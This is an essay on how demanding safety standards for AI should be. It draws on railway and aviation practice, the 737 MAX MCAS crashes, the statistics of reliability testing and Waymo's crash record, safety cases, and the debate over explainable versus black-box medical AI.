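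The safeguard costs the same at both sites and averts the same half a death. It is required at site A because each person there already faces a risk at the limit of what HSE tolerates. At site B the risk to each person is trivial, so the owner may decline to install it. With the rounder value of £2 million, the ratio would be 3 and neither result would change. But if the people at risk were workers, the ratio would be exactly at the limit, and a small change in the official value could determine whether the safeguard was required.

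Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved will object to the result at site A. At the official value, £3 million spent elsewhere should prevent about 1.2 deaths, so requiring the safeguard may result in more deaths overall. The answer has to be that the 500 people at site A face an unusually high risk, often for the benefit of others, and have a stronger claim to protection than people whose risk is negligible.

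Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company can reject a safety measure only if its cost exceeds its benefit by a large enough factor, but the size of that factor remains unsettled. Arup found that two British railways used a factor of 3, a Canadian railway used 3 to 8, and an energy company used anything from 1 to 100, depending on the risk to the individual. The Irish railway multiplies the value of a life by three for accidents in which it has the main duty of care, but halves that value if the victim was acting illegally. A company's statement that it has applied ALARP therefore doesn't show how much weight it gave to safety.

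ORR found that railway companies follow established good practice for most decisions and use cost-benefit analysis only in new or complex cases. When Nexus, which runs the Tyne and Wear Metro, looked for ways to prevent escalator accidents, it judged re-engineering the escalators grossly disproportionate because most of the injuries were minor. Instead, it paid for a campaign aimed at vulnerable people, people with luggage and people who had been drinking.

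Developers of new kinds of AI have less established good practice to follow, so they would have to rely more on the calculation, but they often can't say how many deaths a safeguard would prevent. They would also have to count any harm the safeguard causes. ORR reports that HSE's guidance is to subtract any risk that a measure transfers within the same hazard. By the same reasoning, if adding a safeguard delayed a diagnostic system by a year and the delay caused more deaths than the safeguard would ever prevent, no disproportion factor could justify the safeguard.

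### At least as safe as the old railway

Some railway engineers compare a new system directly with an old one. Under the French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new signalling system, for example, must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent system already in service. Britain allows a similar comparison. According to the Office of Rail and Road, anyone making a significant change to the mainline railway must assess the hazards by following codes of practice, comparing the change with a similar reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly.

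This rule would let the villagers have their automated ferry. It also becomes stricter over time, because each improvement sets the standard for the next system. But if the old system is unsafe, a new one can pass and still be unsafe, and engineers who could cheaply make it much safer have no reason to do so unless ALARP also applies.

Because the French rule applies to "overall" safety, a system can pass it while becoming more dangerous in one respect, if it becomes sufficiently safer in another. The self-driving cars in the previous section's invented city would pass because they saved lives overall, even though they killed more pedestrians. According to ORR, British health and safety law does not let a firm offset one risk against another in this way and requires it to control each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator who used the comparative rule for AI would have to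 decide whether to apply it to the total risk or to the risk faced by each group of people.

### What aviation requires of software

Probability targets suit parts that wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error causes the same failure whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. Engineers therefore rarely try to assign failure rates to code. Instead, they control how people write and check it, with stricter controls when the possible failure is more severe. The FAA calls this development assurance and says aviation adopted it because methods meant for simpler systems might not cover complex, highly integrated ones.

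The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which American and European regulators recognise. Developers start with what the system must do, break it down into detailed requirements and write code to fulfil them. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, so that the program contains no code without a purpose. Reviewers check each stage, and for the most critical software, people who did not produce the work must do many of the reviews.

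The tests must also exercise the logic of the code. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition affects the result on its own. Suppose a warning sounds if an aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. Three tests are enough here. The warning must sound when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and stay silent when the aircraft is low with its wheels down or high with its wheels up.

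None of this explains to the pilot why the software did something at a particular moment. Pilots learn from manuals and training what a system does and how to respond if it fails. Assessors receive the detailed account before anyone flies with the software. Pilots thus rely on software that they can't follow themselves but that someone else has been able to follow line by line.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, contrasted the orderly development of critical software with machine learning, in which developers train a model, measure its performance and adjust it until the results are satisfactory. They wrote that the standards of the time gave no basis for assuring such systems. A developer can require a car to recognise pedestrians but cannot break that requirement down into rules about pixels, which is why the developer is using machine learning.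 No one can say which requirement a given weight in the resulting network fulfils.

Tests of the code's logic also become much less informative. Processing a single photograph can run nearly all of a network's code, so one test could cover almost every line and still reveal little about how the network treats the next photograph. McDermid and colleagues mention image systems that misclassify an object after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, a fault that an assessor would not have found by reading every line of code.

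European regulators are trying to adapt the method. In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency described a process it calls learning assurance, in which developers specify the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the model on data kept out of training, and check that it still behaves as expected once installed on the aircraft's hardware. The paper covers models that assist people or work alongside them, but not models that keep learning in service. The agency also asks for explanations suited to engineers and users. In November 2025 it began consulting on formal guidance.

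This restores part of what the traditional method provided. Assessors can trace where the data came from and why the developers chose them, and can check that the data include night landings or wet runways. They still cannot trace an output to a requirement, so the case for safety has to rely more on testing.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that governments have made progress with guidance on AI, but that guidance alone cannot satisfy the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. The committee behind the report wants manufacturers to show that a system is "sufficiently safe" before it is broadly used, whereas the present approach is often to investigate after an accident. The committee notes that machine learning is already common in medical imaging, where a practitioner uses it for advice and remains responsible for the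 patient. Many safety-critical fields would not accept that arrangement, because they expect a system to be safe without a human stepping in.

The committee's demand would be excessive for a tool such as AI Consult in Nairobi, as long as clinicians catch its bad advice. If they usually accept whatever it recommends, the tool is in effect operating on its own, and the stricter standard should apply.

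### A system that acts only at the last moment

Designers can also build priorities about harm into the system itself. The US Air Force did this with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin for its F-16 fighters. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

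The developers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the crash. They put the system's main purpose last because a system that took control whenever there was some danger would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and could cause a crash, for example by pulling up into another aircraft. Pilots would soon switch it off. The developers therefore made it wait until an alert pilot would already have reacted, and accepted that it would miss some crashes that earlier intervention could have prevented.

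The system entered service in 2014, and the Air Force has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. It uses fixed rules rather than a learned model, so its record is weak evidence on whether machine learning can meet such requirements. It is better evidence that a strict limit on the harm a system causes can make people more willing to use it. The same problem can arise in a clinic, where doctors will learn to dismiss warnings from a tool that interrupts them too often.

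The ranking would be harder to defend for a machine that has to act routinely. A self-driving car cannot wait until the last moment to start driving, and every decision it makes could harm somebody. For such a car, "do no harm" can at most mean causing less harm than human drivers would, perhaps with extra protection for people outside the car.

### MCAS and the cost of underrating a hazard

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the aviation method can go wrong. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines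 Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The FAA allows major failures to be 10,000 times as frequent as catastrophic ones. It also bans designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, but that ban does not cover major failures. Relying on one sensor could therefore seem acceptable.

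Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so the pilots in the tests had an easier task than the pilots in the crashes. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

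Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They needed to know that something could move the tail without their command, what that would feel like and how to stop it, but they did not need an explanation of each of its outputs. Users of an AI system need the same kind of information, whether or not we require explanations of individual decisions.

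Under the severity table, the rules would have prohibited the design if Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic. The method's weakness is that the manufacturer proposes the rating, has a commercial interest in a low one and may know more about the system than the regulator does. Anyone who adapts the method for AI should have independent people check the severity ratings and test, with real users under realistic conditions, any assumption that a human will catch the error. Congress drew a similar conclusion, and on its instruction the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond.

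### How far the precedent reaches

Airlines carry billions of passengers a year under some of the strictest safety rules in any industry, which is good evidence that demanding standards need not keep a useful technology out of use. It is weaker evidence that AI would spread as widely under equally strict rules, because aviation had time to reach that standard. Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the record of airliners already flying, after decades in which many more people died per hour of flight. Requiring today's aviation standard of a new AI system from the start would demand something aviation did not achieve at that stage. People today might not tolerate as many deaths as early aviation caused, but that is a reason to start AI in less dangerous uses and does not show that AI can already meet aviation's current standard.

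We also see only the technology that was approved. Aviation has had false rejections too, and regulators have sometimes corrected them. In 2014 the FAA simplified approval for a device that warns pilots of small aircraft when they are close to stalling, because the usual process had made it too expensive for many owners. The FAA required that the device only give advice and that its failure not endanger the aircraft.

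The strict limits also depend on investigation. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorders, publish what they find and recommend changes to every aircraft of that type. Britain's railways have a similar body, which ORR describes as investigating accidents without apportioning blame. These investigations correct the estimates that engineers made before approval, as they did for MCAS. A hospital, however, may never learn of a missed diagnosis. If a health service copied aviation's limits without a way to find and investigate such errors, it could not tell whether any system met those limits.

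AI can also spread much faster than aircraft. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes revealed a fault, when it had been in service for less than two years and airlines had fewer than 400 of them. A software company can send a new AI model to thousands of hospitals in a day, so a similar fault could harm many more people before the first investigation is complete. Limiting how quickly a system spreads would give investigators some of the time that aviation investigators had, and would let a regulator set a less demanding standard for the first few users than for everyone.

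## What testing can and cannot prove

A trust standard can be too demanding because nobody could show that even a safe system meets it. Aviation engineers calculate the failure rate of hardware from its parts, but nobody can do this for a neural network. A developer therefore has to run the whole system and count its failures, which can take centuries if failures are rare.

### The rule of three

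Suppose a system has a small probability *r* of failing in each hour of use, whatever happened in the hours before. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − *r*, and its chance of getting through *n* hours is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *r*, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure:

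e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Testing can be measured in hours, miles or patients. Showing that software makes a fatal error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 treatments takes about 30,000 treatments with no fatal errors, which a group of hospitals could manage. Showing that it makes fewer than one fatal error in a billion hours takes three billion hours with none, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

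*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles.

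The 95% figure describes only how often the test would pass cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Many safer cars would fail the test.

| True death rate of the cars, compared with human drivers | Chance of completing 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| One tenth | 74% |

Cars that would halve road deaths have a 78% chance of failing this test and being wrongly rejected. A regulator can allow one death, but must then require about 435 million miles to keep the same confidence, and these cars would still have a 69% chance of failing.

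Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars would have to drive if some deaths were expected and the test had to recognise safer cars most of the time. If *h* is the human death rate and *c* the cars' true rate, the distance is

*n* = *c* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *c*))²

A test might be required to give cars that are no safer than human drivers at most a 5% chance of approval, and safer cars an 80% chance. If the cars are 20% safer, the test would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a fleet of 100. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance, so cars that are 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. By then, the human death rate used for comparison would be out of date. The American rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

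It takes much less driving to show improvement on more common events. The fleet would need to drive 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement for reported injuries and 65 million miles for reported crashes. A regulator could ask for evidence about injuries and infer that deaths would fall too, but that inference could be wrong, because a car might avoid most slow collisions in town and still handle a rare high-speed emergency worse than a person would.

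Many medical standards are easier to test because the existing care that AI is compared with fails so often. If clinicians miss 10% of cases of some disease and software misses 8% (invented figures), a trial with about 2,500 patients with the disease in each group would have an 80% chance of showing the difference. The rule of three is a serious obstacle only for standards that require harm to be very rare.

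### Debugging, backup versions and track records

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether better methods could get round the problem. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA. It considered software that must fail less than once in 10 million hours, such as the software in flight controls.

Programmers usually test software until it fails, repair the fault and start again. Statisticians have developed models that use the record of failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experimental program. As programmers removed the first six faults, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. The model predicted that they would have to remove 23 faults before the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight fell to one in a billion, and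 that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the faults causing the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before and the next fault takes longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

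Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everybody. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A hospital that uses two AI models to check each other should expect shared failures too if the developers trained both models on similar scans.

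Testing may not reveal the dependence either. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing will probably pass without a joint failure, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini also found that, for someone who starts with no opinion about the software, a run without failure gives only a 50% chance that the software will run for as long again before failing. A tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion. Someone who expects a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have been almost as confident before the test.

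The developer's track record could be a good reason for such a belief, but it does not help much. If we again start with no opinion, and a firm's method has met the target in all *n* of its projects, the probability that it will do so next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore wanted engineers to design systems that others can check, by keeping designs simple, changing proven designs in small steps, and putting the functions most important for safety into small separate units. Mathematical proof can also show that a program has a particular property, but Johnson and Butler point out in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers designed the system with proof in mind. Even then, the proof applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings,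 and that description may be wrong.

Even with all this evidence, Littlewood and Strigini thought nobody could know that complex software had reached the highest levels of reliability until it had been in use for a very long time. They preferred to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate equipment. Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of which they found "very appealing". One was to lower the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, and the other was to give up on confirming it by experiment.

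Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that engineers could now simulate very long periods of use, but that the result was only as good as the simulator and the method of deciding which outputs were correct. They stood by their main message but said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, found that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

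Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, but can process each in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 months of testing to show that it meets their one-in-a-billion target. Software that reads scans is fast enough, but the test would require more than 400 million scans, and somebody would have to know the correct reading of each one.

### Waymo's driverless miles

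Google's self-driving car project, later renamed Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and was involved in 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock report that researchers who compared these cars with human drivers could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths, because the cars had not driven far enough.

Waymo later removed the drivers and expanded. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers its driverless trips up to January 2025 and compares its cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections. They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and fewer crashes with serious injuries overall. They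 were not significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

The researchers worked for Waymo, but they took its crash data from reports that federal regulators require and publish. The figures for human drivers are less certain because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss a quarter of injuries. Researchers have to correct for this, and the size of the correction affects the result, but it is unlikely to account for a difference as large as 96%.

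At the national rate, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a record with no deaths over that distance would prove little. Waymo reported 127 million miles by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But human drivers would have only about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and the national rate is only a rough benchmark for city streets.

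The human rate counts every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison must do the same for Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but it would have failed a test that allowed no deaths. A regulator who insisted on such a test would be ignoring strong evidence about injuries while waiting, perhaps for years, for evidence about deaths.

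Crash counts can also miss hazards. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Austin's school district reported similar violations. Nobody was reported hurt, so an injury count would miss these events, but driving past a stopped school bus can kill a child. Investigators should also look for dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused harm.

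### What resets the count

Waymo changed its software to deal with the school buses, but Austin's school district reported further violations after the change. In December 2025 the company issued a recall, which took the form of a software update. After each update, it is unclear how many of the miles driven on earlier versions still count as evidence of safety.

In the strictest view, tests run before a repair don't count as evidence for the repaired software, because it is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair through testing was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

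The strict view, applied literally, would make updates almost impossible. If a company updated its cars every month and had to drive 275 million miles without a death each time, it would need 15,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. This testing would also delay updates that fix known dangers. According to the National Academies, most safety standards and regulations already require manufacturers to test a changed system and have it certified again. The National Academies expect machine learning to require more such rules because developers may update models continually.

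A more reasonable rule would base the amount of new evidence required on what changed. A developer can run the new version on every difficult case from the past and check that it does at least as well as the old one. Passing shows that the update has not made the system worse on those cases, though it may still have caused problems in others. More of the earlier evidence remains useful when a change affects only one separate part of the system than when a whole network is retrained, because retraining can alter the network's response to any input.

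Evidence of reliability can also weaken when a developer uses the same software in a new environment. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no method for converting a result from one environment to another. Waymo's record up to January 2025 came from city streets, and the company began offering freeway trips to the public that November. The earlier miles were good evidence that the cars could recognise other vehicles, but weak evidence about merging at 65 miles per hour.

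The same applies within a single test if some groups of cases are rare. Suppose software reads 30,000 scans without a dangerous mistake, but only 3,000 come from a new type of scanner and 300 from children (these figures are also invented).

| Scans in the test | Number without a dangerous mistake | Highest error rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
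| From the new scanner | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| From children | 300 | 1 in 100 |

A children's hospital that bought the software based on the first row could face an error rate 100 times as high as it expected. A general hospital that replaced its scanners or began to treat more children would face the same problem more gradually. Hospitals therefore need to know which patients and equipment the developer tested, and to notice when their own patients or equipment begin to differ. A clinic that uses a model over the internet, as Penda does in Nairobi, also needs the supplier to tell it when the model changes.

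### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks the main claim down into smaller ones that tests, calculations or knowledge of the design can support. Each claim must be precise because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains.

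Imagine that an AI system sets doses of a strong painkiller and that the hospital's standard allows a fatal overdose in no more than 1 in 10 million doses. Testing the system as a whole would take 30 million doses without a fatal overdose. The developer instead adds a limiter, a short separate program that looks up the maximum dose for the patient's weight and blocks anything higher. The safety case then rests on two tests:

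- In 30,000 realistic cases, the AI never recommends a dangerous dose, so it does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.
- The limiter blocks all of 30,000 deliberately excessive doses, so it lets through fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them.

A patient receives an overdose only if the AI recommends one and the limiter lets it through. Multiplying the two rates gives less than 1 in 100 million, ten times better than the standard requires. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true is at least 90%. The developer needed 60,000 test cases instead of 30 million.

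Now suppose both programs read the patient's weight from the same record, and one record in 100,000 overstates the weight so much that the AI recommends a fatal dose and the limiter accepts it. The real rate of overdoses is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the permitted rate. The first test had a 74% chance of containing no such record. The second could not reveal the problem, because the testers gave the limiter correct weights. But a reviewer could see from a diagram of the system that both programs depend on the same record, and ask for a bed that weighs the patient.

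To find this fault, the reviewer would need to understand only where the AI's data come from and what happens to its output, not its weights. A safety case can therefore justify using a black box if simpler parts around it can prevent the worst outcomes. This is harder for a self-driving car because no simple program can tell in every situation whether braking or swerving is safer, so more of the safety case has to be about the model itself.

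McDermid and colleagues doubt that methods for checking machine learning will become as rigorous as those for conventional software, so they think explanations of a model may become more important as evidence. They suggest that showing how a model makes decisions is one way to gain confidence in handing decisions over to it. For example, a model might learn to recognise pneumonia partly from a mark that one hospital's portable X-ray machine leaves on its images, because staff use that machine for the sickest patients. The model would do well in tests at that hospital but badly at a hospital with different machines. Someone who could see that the model relied on the mark would know that the first hospital's results do not apply to the second.

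This kind of insight can show that a test result is weaker evidence than it seems, but it rarely shows that a model is safe. A developer who removed the mark from the images would still have to test the model at the second hospital. McDermid and colleagues also suggest using explanations of important outputs once a system is in service, so that operators can revise the safety case when an assumption proves wrong.

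A safety case can also give false assurance. The developer usually writes it and wants approval, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that people tend to combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. Evidence of good development practice is a common example. In 2011 they wrote that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for electronic systems, still did not agree on how reliable they could expect a system to be if its developers had followed the recommended practices. A regulator should therefore ask which claim each piece of evidence supports, and have someone independent look for any assumption that, like the shared weight record, would undermine several claims at once if it were wrong.

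## When to require an explanation

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped develop modern neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

### What the ban would cost

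If the figures are right, the ban costs ten cures in every hundred patients, and it is hard to think of an explanation worth that much. But somebody measured the 90% at particular hospitals, and the next hospital may have different patients and equipment. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the cure rate there falls to 60%. The expected number of cures per hundred patients is then

90 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p* = 90 − 30*p*

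which drops below the human surgeon's 80 once *p* exceeds one in three.

| Chance that the AI's cure rate falls to 60% (invented figures) | Cures per 100 if the hospital uses the AI | Cures per 100 if it uses the human | Cures per 100 if it finds out first and then chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5 | 80 | 89.5 |
| 20% | 84 | 80 | 88 |
| 33% | 80 | 80 | 86.7 |
| 50% | 75 | 80 | 85 |

The last column shows the most an explanation could be worth to these patients. At a 20% chance of failure, a hospital that knew beforehand whether the AI would work there could cure four more patients per hundred, by using the AI if it would work and the human if it would not. An explanation might reveal this, for example by showing that the AI depends on a type of scanner the hospital does not have. It would seldom show for certain whether the AI would work, so its actual value would be lower.

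Counting failures is another way to find out. The hospital could decide to stop if five of the first 20 operations failed. It would then have about a 4% chance of stopping an AI that cures 90% of patients and a 5% chance of continuing with one that cures 60%. If the AI cures only 60%, the 20 operations would mean about four fewer cures. But doctors may not know for years whether a patient is cured, and the AI could operate on hundreds of people in the meantime. The hospital could watch for an earlier sign of failure, such as tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue. If there is no such sign, advance warning from an explanation becomes more valuable.

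### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London published an influential argument against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have treated mood disorders with lithium for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argued that choosing a less accurate model because doctors can understand it harms patients if it leads to more missed diagnoses. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that, unless some other benefit makes up for the risk, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

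Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that they think a doctor is justified in trusting a dose of chemotherapy if a reliable system recommended it. Their standard for reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces might score well on some set of photographs, but it would fail their standard because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

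The comparison with drugs is fair up to a point, but lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change with the scanner. Drugs also normally go through trials in patients before doctors may prescribe them. Babic, Gerke and colleagues noted in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that the makers of most AI devices on the American market had only had to show that each was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. London's argument supports accepting a black box without an explanation only when good trials support its use.

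### How an explanation can mislead

Developers often try to avoid choosing between accuracy and understanding by adding a post hoc explanation. As Babic, Gerke and colleagues describe it, the developer usually trains a second, simpler model to imitate the black box, using the black box's outputs as training data instead of the patients' true diagnoses. The simpler model might be a list of weights showing that age and blood pressure mattered most. The black box still makes the prediction, and the doctor sees the simpler model's explanation of it.

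A simple model that explains a black box by imitating it cannot match it perfectly, or the hospital could use the simple model instead. In a hypothetical example, a black box reads 1,000 scans and a simple rule reproduces 950 of its outputs, which makes the rule 95% faithful. If the black box made 50 mistakes, they could be the same 50 outputs that the rule fails to reproduce, and the explanation would then be wrong in every case where the doctor needed it.

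Babic, Gerke and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because the doctor feels that she understands the black box better but does not. They add that changing a few pixels of an image can produce a quite different explanation, and that an inaccurate explanation of a decision can mislead an accident investigator. Requiring a faithful explanation for every output would also discourage developers from using complex models that are hard to imitate, even when they are more accurate. They would prefer regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it.

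They make an exception for scarce resources. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide which patients get one, they would have it use an interpretable model from the start, even if that model is somewhat less accurate, because the patients who are refused have a claim to know the rules.

Two of the same researchers have since proposed justification as a substitute for explanation. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu distinguish the reason someone acted from a reason that makes the act right. A doctor might prescribe an antibiotic because she is in a hurry, but the prescription could still be justified because the patient has a bacterial infection. They argue that post hoc methods cannot recover why a model produced its output, but that people can still give good reasons for relying on the model, and that it deserves trust if they can.

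Justifying an output without knowing how the model produced it works well when people can check the output against independent knowledge. A pharmacist, for example, can justify a recommended dose from the patient's weight and kidney function. It works less well when a model flags a cancer that no radiologist can see. The only justification then is the model's track record, which is adequate only if it applies to this patient.

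### Readable models and the asthma rule

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that hospitals don't usually have to sacrifice accuracy to get a model they can understand. Her 2019 argument, which Hatherley and colleagues summarise, is about data made up of meaningful items, such as age, test results and previous illnesses. Once such data are properly prepared, she wrote, interpretable models often do as well as neural networks. They can even end up more accurate, because developers who can see what a model is doing can correct the data and try again. Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only where no interpretable model can match them.

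The disagreement is mainly about data such as images and genetic sequences. Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept that complex models may have little advantage over interpretable ones with a few structured medical records, but they expect interpretable models to lose real accuracy with images and genetic sequences. Rudin and Joanna Radin cite work in which developers built interpretable image models without losing much accuracy. In his Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra doubts that interpretable models will keep up with complex ones, because their designers have to build in human understanding of a disease, and he does not expect that understanding to grow as fast as data and computing power.

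A developer can measure the difference in accuracy between interpretable and opaque models for a particular task, so a regulator does not have to decide who is right in general. In *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*, Petkovic (2022) reports that in several biomedical applications, models using only the most informative 2–4% of the available measurements were almost as accurate as models using all of them. Rudin's rule, taken literally, would require proof that no adequate interpretable model exists, which nobody can supply. A regulator could instead require developers to make a serious attempt to build an interpretable model and report how many more patients it would misdiagnose than the opaque one.

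*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a well-known example in favour of readable models. It describes a model built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could use the prediction to decide whom to treat at home. The model adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, and a doctor can inspect every contribution on a graph. One contribution lowered the predicted risk for people with asthma.

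The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had often sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and fewer of them died as a result. But a hospital that sent such patients home because the model rated their risk as low would have withheld the care that had lowered their death rate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that five of 100 such patients die with intensive care and 30 would die without it. The model predicts a 5% risk, and a test on more patients from the same hospitals confirms the prediction because those patients also went to intensive care. More testing of this kind would only increase people's confidence in the model. A randomised trial of the model's use would reveal the error, but some patients might die during it. Doctors who looked at the graph could see the problem in advance and remove the asthma term. An ordinary neural network trained on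 the same records might have learned the same rule and others like it, but doctors could not have found and removed them in this way.

This is a better argument for requiring explanations than the fear that black boxes are inaccurate, because here the predictions were accurate but acting on them would have been dangerous. It depends on the person reading the explanation knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the model had predicted a lower risk for patients with some obscure blood result, the doctors might not have known whether this was an error or a discovery.

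Post hoc methods can also help to find such rules. A developer who sees that asthma has a large effect on a black box's predictions can alter that entry in thousands of records and see how the predictions change. Petkovic recommends that developers and independent certifiers use explanation tools to check whether a model relies on something that makes no medical sense. Even Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept post hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test, though a doctor who has five minutes with one patient cannot test them.

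### When doctors ignore the better system

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that preferring the most accurate black box can itself be a lethal prejudice, because patients benefit from an accurate output only if somebody acts on it. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. Experts are especially prone to this, and it is more common when the algorithm seems opaque.

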